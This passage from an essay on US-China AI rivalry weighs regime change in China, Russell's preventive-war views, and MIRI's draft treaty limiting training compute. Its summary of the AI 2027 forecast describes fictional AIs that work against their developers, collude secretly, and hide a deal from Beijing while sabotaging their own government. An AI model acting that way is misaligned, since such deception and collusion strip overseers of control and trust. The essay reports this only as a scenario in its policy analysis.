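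A lead would frighten China less if Beijing knew what the United States planned to do with it. Aschenbrenner at least names terms, though he would offer them only when China was about to lose. Anthropic's paper rejects the idea of a finishing line and describes an ongoing contest for advantage. If the contest never ends, Beijing cannot know when Washington will decide it is far enough ahead to lift the controls or share the benefits. The IFP proposal to start work on joint guidelines now would let the two governments discuss those terms while each still has something to offer, and the United States could begin without giving up any of its lead.

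## Regime change in China as an answer to the race

An agreement is only worth making with a government that will keep it. Anyone who thinks the Chinese Communist Party never will might conclude that the race can end safely only when someone else governs China. Many Americans hope for a change of government there, but hardly anyone has proposed regime change as a way to restrain the AI race, and no prominent writer on AI appears to have made the full case for it in public.

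### A hope with few open advocates

The plainest statements about regime change in China come from two pieces on foreign policy, neither of them about AI. *In Search of Victory vs China and Russia* (RealClearWorld, 2021) wishes for a "Soviet-style collapse" in China but doubts that it will happen, because Xi Jinping's leadership looks nothing like the Soviet Union's in its last years and bankrupting China seems impossible. It adds that changes of regime there have typically killed tens of millions of people. The Reagan Foundation's *Why We Are Losing* favors frustrating the Chinese Communist Party's ambitions but admits that the United States would have limited influence over what followed.

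People who write about AI more often say that America must win, without saying what should then happen to the loser. In *Winning Arms Races*, Gwern asks whether they would hack China's AI projects, bomb them, buy the Party off with a share of the technology, or just enjoy a year of fast growth until the Chinese systems arrived. A government that had won one race and feared another would have an obvious motive to remove its rival. Still, wanting America to win doesn't imply secretly wanting to overthrow the Party. Aschenbrenner, for example, would promise China non-interference.

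Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, separates three fears that people often leave unstated when they talk about "winning the race": that China will conquer or control the United States, that it will become so rich and admired that other countries copy its system, and that it will use AI to make its own government impossible to overthrow. He thinks people who hold the last fear are really asking for China to remain open to conquest, a position he calls "bellicose". He finds Amodei unusually direct in expressing this fear when he warns that AI could make autocracies "extremely difficult to reform or overthrow", but Panickssery names nobody who openly calls for overthrowing the Party. Amodei's warning can also be read more mildly, as wanting the Chinese people to keep the power to remove their rulers without wanting Americans to do it for them.

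Panickssery thinks the fear of Chinese conquest is unfounded. China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, while the United States has more than 700, and it spends 1.7% of its national income on its armed forces, compared with 3.4% for the United States. He goes too far in saying that China has never tried to overthrow a foreign government covertly, since Mao's government armed communist insurgents in Burma and supported others in Malaya and Thailand. He also concedes that past restraint may say little about future behavior. A European in 1895 could have concluded from the United States' tiny army that it was no threat, and would soon have been proved wrong. A country that alone had superintelligence might be tempted by conquests that it could not have carried out before.

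### The argument, step by step

The first argument for regime change is that a closed dictatorship is hard to trust, because it can hide an AI project from its own press and courts as well as from foreigners. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* cites the Chinese Communist Party's suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19. A worse example is the Soviet Union, which signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then built the largest secret biological weapons programme in history.

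But the Soviet dictatorship also let American inspectors watch it destroy more than 1,800 missiles under a 1987 treaty. The inspections began in 1988, three years before the Communist Party fell, so a change of policy was enough without a change of government. Democracies can also break agreements when they elect someone who opposes them. In 2018 President Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. The argument from trust is therefore a much stronger reason to insist on inspections than to insist on a new government.

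Another argument for regime change is that AI could make the Party's rule permanent. Dictators have always depended on people who might refuse an order. In August 1991 elite Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the hardliners' coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. A government that relied on drones and automated censors would not face that risk. If this is right, the chance of a peaceful change from within may soon disappear, and anyone who thinks the world needs one has a reason to hurry. The danger is real, but it isn't unique to China, since a small group of Americans who controlled the best AI could also do without loyal soldiers.

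Even if both earlier claims are true, it doesn't follow that lasting safety requires a different government in Beijing. The next government might be no better. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, points out that the end of communist rule in Russia eventually led to Vladimir Putin. A democratic China might also want its own superintelligence. Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons even though they were democracies and American allies. Nobody can control when a revolution happens, either, and the most pessimistic forecasts now put dangerous AI only months away.

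### The bloodless coup in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story with two endings, comes closest to connecting AI with the fall of the Party. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. In the "slowdown" ending, the leading American company discovers that its best model is working against it, shuts the model down and builds safer ones, losing its lead. By December 2027 the two countries' AIs are about equally capable, but the American company has five times as much compute. China wants both sides to slow down and is considering war if it can't get that. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but they reach no agreement because neither government wants to be seen giving in.

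In February 2028 the American AI offers the president three choices. He can hold back and let China overtake the United States, make a deal, or race until the United States can crush China militarily or "destroy them from the inside without firing a shot". The president chooses to race, a strategy the AI sums up as "We win, they lose", echoing Ronald Reagan's description of his aim in the Cold War.

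That July the Chinese AI secretly contacts the American one and admits that it cares nothing for China. The two agree to divide the resources of space, and the Chinese AI will accept the overthrow of its own government in return for a few percent more of them. They present the public with a peace treaty that seems to give both countries nearly everything they want. The American AI tells the White House about the whole discussion, while the Chinese AI tells Beijing only about the treaty. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread across China. The Party tries to suppress them, but its own AI sabotages these attempts, and a bloodless coup, assisted by drones, leads to elections. Most countries then join a world government under obvious American control.

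Panickssery places this overthrow in the scenario's "race" ending, but it happens in the "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues say repeatedly that this ending is a forecast, not a recommendation. They do not endorse many of the choices in it, and they think it makes optimistic assumptions about how easily people could make AI safe.

The story is a poor model for anyone who wants to restrain the race. The treaty ends the race in 2028 and the Party falls about two years later, so the winner brings about regime change only after the race is over. This is possible only because China has lost control of its AI, which restraint is supposed to prevent. Regime change in China also does not guarantee democracy in the United States. A committee of executives and officials controls the American AI, and the scenario leaves open whether the committee gives up its power or keeps it permanently.

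A Chinese official who read the scenario would also learn that a treaty enforced by AI might be a trap. According to *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, people in China could open the scenario's website without special software, but Chinese-language reports about it left out the revolution and the coup.

### Victory without force

*No Substitute for Victory* (Gallagher and Pottinger, 2024), published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 2024, makes the most influential recent case for hoping that the Chinese Communist Party loses power, though it isn't about AI. It argues that the United States should win its competition with China instead of managing it. Mike Gallagher was then the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. They would count it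 as victory if China's rulers gave up trying to defeat the United States and its friends, and if the Chinese people were inspired to explore forms of government that don't rely on repression.

Gallagher and Pottinger wrote that they were not calling for "forcible regime change, subversion, or war". They wanted more military spending, tighter limits on China's access to American technology and an end to diplomacy that they thought produced only calm. A month later, in *The Washington Post*, they described their hope for China as "an essential American idea" that most presidents since Woodrow Wilson had shared.

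ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?* collects replies from critics who were not reassured. Doshi noted that the essay calls a China free from communist dictatorship "the only workable destination", which makes the end of Party rule the goal whatever the method. Jessica Chen Weiss and James Steinberg, both formerly of the State Department, expected the policy to strengthen the Party by letting it appeal to nationalism. Paul Heer, formerly the American intelligence community's chief East Asia analyst, doubted that allies would adopt such a goal.

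In their reply in *What Does America Want from China?*, Pottinger and Gallagher again deny that they seek regime change. They borrow a line from the historian Richard Pipes, who advised Reagan on the Soviet Union and wanted to let communism "subvert itself". Declining to help a government survive is different from overthrowing it, but the difference may matter little to the Chinese Communist Party, which, according to the Reagan Foundation, sees all opposition at home as the work of foreign enemies.

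### What a government does when it expects to be overthrown

Doshi's strongest criticism was that if Beijing decided the Americans wanted total victory, it would have "little reason to exercise restraint". He was referring to the whole rivalry, but the point is especially damaging to any plan for restraining AI.

In the worked example with invented payoffs, a state facing a 20% risk of catastrophe had to be 67% sure that its rival would hold back before it would do the same. That assumed that losing the race was worth 0. If the Party expects that losing would also mean its overthrow, and values that at −100, it has to be 80% sure.

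There is a worse problem if the Party thinks the Americans will try to overthrow it even when both sides hold back. The Party valued mutual restraint at 60 and racing alone at 40. If it sees more than a 12.5% chance that the Americans will use the calm to overthrow it, restraint is worth less than 40, and the Party will race even against a rival certain to hold back. A trustworthy inspector could not fix this, because the Party would no longer be worried about cheating on AI.

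Libya gives dictators a recent example of the risk of disarming. In 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up the country's nuclear weapons programme in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and the rebels killed him. North Korea's government said publicly that Libya had been foolish to disarm, and went on to greatly expand its own nuclear arsenal.

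Pottinger and Gallagher reply first that Chinese leaders have believed for decades that the United States wants to hold them down, including when it was helping their economy grow, so stating American hopes honestly does little harm. They can quote Doshi's own book on the Party's fear of America during the years of friendly engagement. Their second reply, also from Pipes, is that communist dictatorships become more aggressive when they feel comfortable and less so when they worry about their ability to govern. Pottinger and Gallagher think the friendlier American policy of the 1970s invited Soviet aggression, which eased only after Washington became more confrontational.

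The Reagan years are the best evidence for these replies. Reagan predicted in 1982 that Marxism-Leninism would end up on the "ash-heap of history", yet in 1987 the Soviet government signed the treaty that sent American inspectors to its missile sites. So a government can make an important arms agreement with people who openly hope it will disappear. ChinaTalk cautions that tension in 1983 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and that Reagan needed Gorbachev as a partner. Xi has studied the Soviet collapse and draws the opposite lesson to Gorbachev's. He complained that "nobody was a real man" and nobody resisted when the end came.

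The Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear warheads, so its leaders knew that the Americans could not remove them from power by force. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* bases its case on this, arguing that the Soviet Union was safe however far it fell behind, but would have taken drastic action if the Americans had begun to build a device that could shoot down its missiles. Superintelligence might be such a device. Reagan's success should therefore be little comfort to anyone who believes that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive advantage. People who doubt this have less reason to worry about Beijing's reaction, but also less reason to fear a Chinese victory.

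An American government could reduce the problem by promising to leave the Party in power if the Party kept an agreement. But the promise would not be convincing if the government also described the end of Party rule as the only workable outcome.

### Bertrand Russell and the Soviet bomb

The philosopher Bertrand Russell faced a similar choice after the Second World War. He was famous for opposing the First World War, and later led protests against nuclear weapons. Between 1945 and 1948, while only the United States had the atomic bomb, he argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He feared that if both sides had the bomb, they would eventually use it, and he wanted a world government strong enough to prevent that.

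Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes between demanding a war, threatening one you expect to avoid, and threatening one you expect to fight. From 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly supported a threat that he thought would succeed. In a speech in December 1947 he imagined an alliance telling the Soviet Union, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you", and said he was inclined to think it would give in. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, adds that Russell objected mainly to the Soviet leaders' refusal of international authority and their wish to expand. Russell was a socialist himself and was not set on overthrowing the Soviet system at any cost.

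By 1948 the Soviet Union had rejected the American plan for international control, and communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia. Russell (1948) wrote in a private letter that May that he didn't think the Russians would yield without war. He expected them to overrun Western Europe, where the first atomic bombs would have to be dropped, and to send most educated people to labour camps. He still thought war would be worthwhile. "Communism must be wiped out," he wrote, "and world government must be established." At least in private, he had moved from demanding inspections to demanding an end to communist government. He seems to have done so because he no longer believed that Soviet leaders would ever agree, and saw removing them as the only way left.

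That November, answering questions at a London school, he said the West had three choices: fight before the Soviet Union had the bomb, fight afterwards with frightful destruction, or submit. Newspapers reported this as a call for immediate war, but he denied that it was one.

No Western government delivered Russell's ultimatum. The strategists he consulted had told him that in a few years the West would be stronger and the Soviet Union would still have no bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, less than 16 months after his letter. *Time* later mocked him for urging the West to "lie down before world Communism" after that test, but his views changed more slowly. Perkins finds that he still preferred war to Soviet domination in 1950, and *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* describes a long delay before his anti-communism softened. After both sides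 had hydrogen bombs, he came to see the arms race itself as the main danger.

Russell's three alternatives left out coexistence. The two superpowers later signed several treaties limiting nuclear weapons, and the Soviet system collapsed in 1991 without an invasion. Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government, suggested at the time that the Russians be invited to join, and that if they refused, the others should go ahead without them and keep trying to bring them in. Coexistence is easier to see in hindsight, and Russell's fear was not foolish, since the world came close to nuclear war in 1962. But he was willing to accept the ruin of Western Europe on the basis of two forecasts, one about Soviet leaders, which he had no good way to test, and one about the Soviet bomb, which soon proved wrong. Forecasts about Chinese leaders and Chinese AI are no more reliable than his were.

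### What imposed regime change has achieved

*Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021) reviews a study by the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke, which counts 64 covert and six open American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. The covert methods included assassination, coups, election interference and arming rebels. About 25 of the 64 covert attempts (39%) replaced the leader, and War on the Rocks (2019) reports her finding that most did not stay secret.

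Successful attempts at regime change brought the United States little benefit. Over the next ten years, governments it had installed were no less likely to enter a military dispute with it than governments it had left alone, and those that survived an attempt were considerably more likely to do so. If this pattern held for China, an American plot would most probably leave the same government in power, angrier and with proof that its fears were justified.

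The United States has tried to bring about regime change in China before. In the early 1950s the CIA dropped agents into Manchuria to start a resistance movement. Chinese forces shot down a CIA aircraft in 1952 and held two of the agency's officers, John Downey and Richard Fecteau, for about two decades. The Communist Party had then been in power for three years and had no nuclear weapons.

Replacing a leader is also much easier than creating a democracy. In *Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes examined 70 regime changes that foreigners imposed in the twentieth century. Democracy tended to follow only where a country was already economically developed, had a fairly homogeneous society and had some experience of representative government. Holding elections was not enough on its own. A summary from Harvard's Belfer Center notes that the weak, poor countries whose governments are easiest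 to topple are also the least likely to become democratic afterwards.

China meets one, and perhaps two, of the conditions that help a new democracy last. It is far richer than most of the countries in these studies, and more than 90% of its people are Han Chinese. But mainland China has almost no experience of representative government, and its government is probably harder to overthrow than any in the studies. Taiwan, which has a similar culture, became a democracy in the 1980s and 1990s without an invasion. China's favorable conditions are therefore a better argument for waiting for it to democratize than for trying to overthrow its government.

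The risk of chaos is high even when the old ruler is removed. Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work* reports that more than 40% of states that undergo imposed regime change have a civil war within ten years. *Catastrophic Success* (Downes 2023), which covers two centuries of cases, also found that later leaders were violently removed more often and that conflict between the intervening and target states did not decrease. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Downes and O'Rourke 2016) found that relations between these states worsened more often than they improved.

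These results need careful interpretation because governments don't choose their targets at random. A country targeted by a foreign plot may already be heading for civil war or a quarrel with the plotters. Still, accounting for this bias seems unlikely to make China a promising target. No foreign power has ever overthrown the government of a country with nuclear weapons, so past cases don't provide a success rate for attempting it.

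A Chinese civil war could create a new danger, because a faction could get the country's best AI model just by copying its weights. When the Soviet Union broke up, its nuclear weapons were spread across four new countries, and it took years of work and American money to secure them and return them to Russia. Officers could at least count the warheads to see whether any were missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a similar check wouldn't reveal the theft.

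An advocate could answer that all these attempts relied on human spies, and that AI will be better at the job. *AI 2027* assumes this, and AI models are already very good at breaking into computer networks. But the Party will also use AI to watch for plots. If the Americans had a large enough advantage in AI to organise a safe coup in Beijing, they would presumably have won the race already and would no longer need a coup to restrain it.

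### How much worse a Chinese-led future would be

How much risk to accept in removing the Party depends partly on how bad a Chinese lead in AI would be. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (October 2025), Oscar Delaney is more hopeful than most supporters of an American lead. He thinks ordinary people might live fairly well, and that rulers who knew nobody could overthrow them might even allow more free speech, although he admits that secure dictatorships have rarely relaxed. He still prefers an American lead, mainly because he expects open societies to keep improving their moral ideas, as they did when they extended concern to women, minorities and animals. Without such progress, the future could be pleasant but still fall far short of what was possible.

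Delaney also expects a Chinese lead to make loss of control more likely, because China has fewer people working on the danger and its lead would probably be narrow, so both countries would be rushing. This argument is stronger than the one about moral progress because it doesn't depend on guessing what people will value centuries from now. But it is more about the race than the regime. China could hire more safety researchers without changing its system of government, and they would help under any government.

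The computer scientist Wei Dai, replying to Delaney, was torn but thought he might slightly prefer the Chinese-led future, despite his family's history with the Party. He said some frightening ideas are more common in the West, such as the belief that certain people deserve eternal punishment. David Althaus replied by citing an online survey of more than 1,000 people, in which about 16% to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently supported such punishment, compared with 10% to 14% of Americans. The gap is small and such surveys are noisy, so this is weak evidence.

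Contributors to the LessWrong discussion disagree about who would share the wealth. One expects the Party to spread the gains from AI more fairly than American billionaires would. Another replies that Xi opposes generous welfare, while American voters can change their government every four years if AI takes their jobs. The voters' power to do this is the most persuasive reason to prefer an American lead, provided that elections still matter by then. The discussion also includes the useful point that the real choice is more often about how many months later Chinese AGI arrives, and rarely about whether AGI is American or Chinese.

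Some invented numbers show how much depends on these judgements. Suppose a good American-led future is worth 100 and a nuclear war −200. Suppose also that an attempt at regime change has a 39% chance of producing an equally good result, and otherwise either causes a nuclear war or changes nothing. The table gives the highest chance of war at which the attempt would be worth making.

| Value of a Chinese-led future | If China is certain to lead | If China has a one in five chance of leading |
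|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4% | 1% |
| 0 | 20% | 3% |
| −100 | 61% (every failure) | 6% |

Only someone who thinks that a Chinese-led future is both nearly certain and very bad could accept a large risk of war. Since the United States is ahead, the right-hand column is closer to the present situation. Even those figures are too high, because the 39% comes from covert operations that worked mostly against weak states, and in many of those cases the new government was no improvement. If the true chance of success were half as high, the acceptable risk in that column would also halve.

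## A treaty to halt development: the draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The United States could try to end the race by agreement, whoever governs China. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the most detailed draft of such an agreement in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the two countries stop developing more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, and then bring in or restrain everyone else. They believe superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone, so their treaty is stricter than most supporters of restraint would want. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they are not policymakers and offer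 the text as an illustration.

### Who would run it

Under Article I, each country promises not to build superintelligence, not to let anyone within its borders build it, and not to obstruct reasonable efforts to stop outsiders. The United States and China both have to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

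Article III gives the decisions to an Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, and both must agree to every decision. A technical body under a Director-General would track chips and review research day to day, and could change the limits on its own authority for 30 days in an emergency. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

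### The limits on training

Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. The draft therefore limits the amount of computation used in training, which inspectors can measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

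- **Above 10²² FLOP**, a developer must submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- **Above 10²³ FLOP**, nobody may give further training to a model that existed before the treaty.
- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP**, nobody may train a new model, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

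These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as much computing power to train as the draft would allow for a new model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the draft with three other proposals for a cap, which set it between 10 and 1,000 times higher.

Scher and colleagues want a margin because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. They use an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would come under the cap in just over four years. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computation needed to match an existing model might fall 60-fold each year, which would shorten that time to about 14 months. If the faster estimate is even roughly right, a cap on computation is of little use without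 a limit on research.

### Registering and watching the chips

Article V covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips, but only in registered buildings open to inspection. Each government would give the technical body a list of the chips, with their locations and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving any of them. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had seen it destroyed. The text allows 120 days for all this, though Scher and colleagues expect the search for the smallest clusters to take up to two years.

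New chips are easier to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Under Article VI, inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a registered building, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Article VII covers how the chips are used. People could keep using existing AI models, so inspectors would have to distinguish this use from the training of new ones. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training usually needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If none of this gave enough confidence, the owner would have to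 switch the chips off. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University, concludes that governments could check compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That would involve new monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trusted.

### What the chip checks can miss

All these checks apply to chips that a government has declared. A rival looking for undeclared chips would begin with satellites, which detect large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten find that this works for sites with at least about 10,000 H100s but is much harder for smaller ones. One program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four that used less.

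| Size of site, in H100s | Time to reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | When the draft's authors expect to register it | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | A very large building with its own power lines |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | An unusually large cooling plant |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Something that fits in a 12-metre container |
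| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Nothing, since it fits in one server rack |

Electricity records have the same weakness. A steady demand for 10 megawatts stands out, but it could come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 chips. Chipmakers' sales records help more. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for. Some of these are probably in China. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s there by late 2025.

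In a reply to critics, MIRI's Aaron Scher guessed that chips equivalent to 10,000 to 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring. He hopes this is too few to matter, and points out that hidden chips would wear out and be hard to replace. But even 10,000 would be a serious gap, because a government that gathered them in one place and ran them for a year could do about 300 times as much training as the draft allows for a new model. Satellites might well spot such a site if nobody disguised it, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a disguised site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would stay hidden.

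### Limiting research

Article VIII prohibits or monitors research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on better AI chips and on ways of spreading training across many small sites, which would make cheating easier. Work on a single application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The closest precedent is the American rule that information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

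Controls on chips would miss much of this research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Inspectors would therefore have to watch people. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Article IX provides for interviews with them, checks on where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside former AI laboratories.

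Scher lists 28 possible methods, and a determined government could get around each of them. Auditors see only the organisations they know about. A program that scans a company's code for forbidden research works only if the company hands over all its code. Scientists can lie in interviews, and lie detectors are unreliable. Scher still expects a ban to cut effort on such research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave, but he calls this estimate speculative. The estimate is more convincing for companies and universities than for a secret state project, whose scientists would be following orders.

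AI that can do research itself would make this part of the treaty much weaker. When the draft appeared, Scher thought AI was not yet good enough to drive progress. By June 2026, when Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, he expected AI to do much of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty took effect. A secret project would then need only hidden chips and a copy of a good model, and it would have few human researchers who could be interviewed or might defect. The treaty would also let people keep using the models that existed when it was signed, so inspectors would have to check what people were using those models for as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that such monitoring might become impossible if governments waited too long.

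### Informants and surprise inspections

Article X relies heavily on spying. Each country promises not to block the other's surveillance, including by satellite, and the technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments. Anyone who reports a violation gets legal protection and an offer of asylum for themselves and their family. The draft offers no reward, because a reward might look like payment for betraying one's country. Scher's later paper supports rewards more strongly, citing the American financial regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. But a Chinese engineer at a military site would still have to get a message out and then get her family out of the country before anyone noticed.

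A government with a specific suspicion can ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected country must open the site within 24 hours. Until it does, the other side may watch the site and search vehicles that leave. Each country can face up to 20 such inspections a year.

But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which is stricter. Under that convention, the suspected country cannot refuse an inspection, and only a three-quarters majority of the council can stop one. Even so, no country has ever requested one. A veto could suggest a violation, although an innocent government might also use it to protect a military secret unrelated to AI.

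### From sanctions to force

If a country breaks the rules, Article XI gives it 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council may then order more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. Article XII also allows any member to take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, a member must try peaceful pressure first. It must say publicly what it is attacking and what would end the attack, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a regime. The other members promise not to retaliate.

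The veto also prevents the council from finding the United States or China guilty unless the accused agrees. But a member doesn't need the council's permission to attack, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards, when the attacker can veto any criticism. If one of the two superpowers cheated, the other would have to choose, much as under MAIM, between attacking a nuclear power's data centres and letting the project continue.

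The treaty improves on a bare threat in some ways. It defines the forbidden acts in numbers, so neither side has to guess what is allowed. Inspectors would provide evidence before anyone attacked. A country that complied could keep and use its chips, so it would have a clearer reason to expect that restraint would keep it safe. A register of chips would also partly solve a problem David Abecassis had raised with MAIM, that a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see.

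For a country that never signed, the treaty is deterrence by threat. Scher describes leaders telling such a country that its AI infrastructure frightens them and that they will do almost anything to stop it from building superintelligence, including destroying that infrastructure. The draft presents such attacks as self-defence under the United Nations Charter, but the Charter refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would deny that training a model counts. The members' promise not to retaliate would not bind the country under attack. Members would face threats too. If the agreed checks left doubts about one member, Scher expects the others to demand more invasive checks and threaten to destroy its AI infrastructure if it refused, which he calls "verification at gunpoint".

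Under Article XV, a country leaving the treaty must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It can still be attacked if it then tries to build superintelligence. A small country might accept these terms, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China doing so. Scher and colleagues admit that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions. As one option, they suggest giving each superpower a switch that could permanently shut down the other's chips.

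### Bringing in everyone else

MIRI's confidence about other countries rests mainly on the supply of chips. The treaty would need only Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the three companies, two South Korean and one American, that make most of the fast memory AI chips require. A coalition of the United States, China and their close partners could therefore stop new chips from reaching anyone else. In a separate reply to critics, MIRI proposes offering members access to shared computing and help with monitoring costs. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services, and eventually sanctions. Most countries with many AI chips depend on trade with the United States or China, so the pressure would be considerable.

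The argument is strong for most countries, which would need many years to build an advanced chip industry on their own. It is weaker for a country like Russia, which has nuclear weapons and long experience of sanctions. MIRI hopes for at least as much participation as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside that treaty. The world has survived those failures and North Korea's, but MIRI believes it would not survive one failure with superintelligence.

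If the superpowers refuse to lead, middle powers might form a coalition instead. eva b, a contributor to LessWrong, presents a plan for one that would use checks like those in MIRI's draft and deter even the United States and China from building superintelligence. As members, the Netherlands and South Korea would give the coalition real influence over the supply of chips, but it would have much less military power than the countries it was trying to restrain.

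### What leaders would have to believe

Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They think this would change if leaders came to believe that superintelligence might well kill everyone. They think even a 10% chance of that should be enough. Governments that believed this would accept inspections that now seem intolerable, because a government that cheated would endanger itself too.

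The worked example with invented payoffs gives some support to the 10% figure. If winning the race is worth 100 and mutual restraint 60, a 10% risk of catastrophe makes restraint the better response to a rival's restraint only if catastrophe is worth −300 or less. A leader who took human extinction seriously would surely put it lower. But that leader would still need to verify that the rival was holding back, and the rival's leader would have to fear extinction too.

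MIRI's *Summary* (2026) answers the objection that the political will doesn't exist by saying that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't". A near-disaster or a wave of public support might change leaders' minds. Meanwhile, the two governments could take smaller steps. They could promise not to use AI to attack power grids and hospitals, then set up secure lines of communication and tell each other about large training runs, and later test inspection methods together. These steps would be useful even if the full treaty never came. The reply is less persuasive about when leaders might change their minds, because the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the kind of near-disaster MIRI has in mind, yet the Trump administration still resisted regulation.

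### The Baruch Plan

The United States once proposed something similar for nuclear weapons, when it was the only country that had them. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier serving as President Truman's delegate, presented the plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines onward, and its inspectors could go anywhere. Countries that cheated would be punished, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working.

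The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, with countries banning and destroying the bombs first and discussing controls later, and it refused to give up its veto. In December the United Nations commission voted 10 to 0 for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union was working on its own bomb throughout the negotiations.

MIRI's draft avoids two of the problems that defeated Baruch's plan. Both superpowers keep a veto, and both halt development at the same time, before either has superintelligence, so China would not have to trust a rival that already held the decisive weapon. But Baruch had good reason to oppose the veto, since a great power could use it to escape punishment. Scher and colleagues restored it, which makes their treaty easier for Beijing and Washington to sign but harder to enforce against them.

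A halt would leave the United States with better models and far more computing power than China, and China might object that this made the American advantage permanent. American critics would complain that their country was giving up its lead. Inspectors would also need to enter sensitive sites in a closed society, as they would have in Stalin's Soviet Union. Stalin seems to have wanted a bomb more than he feared a world with two nuclear powers. MIRI's treaty needs leaders who fear superintelligence more than they want it, which careful drafting cannot ensure.

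### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then violated it on a huge scale. The convention, which took effect in 1975, banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government set up a network of apparently civilian laboratories, Biopreparat, which made vaccines and drugs while secretly developing plague, smallpox and anthrax as weapons.

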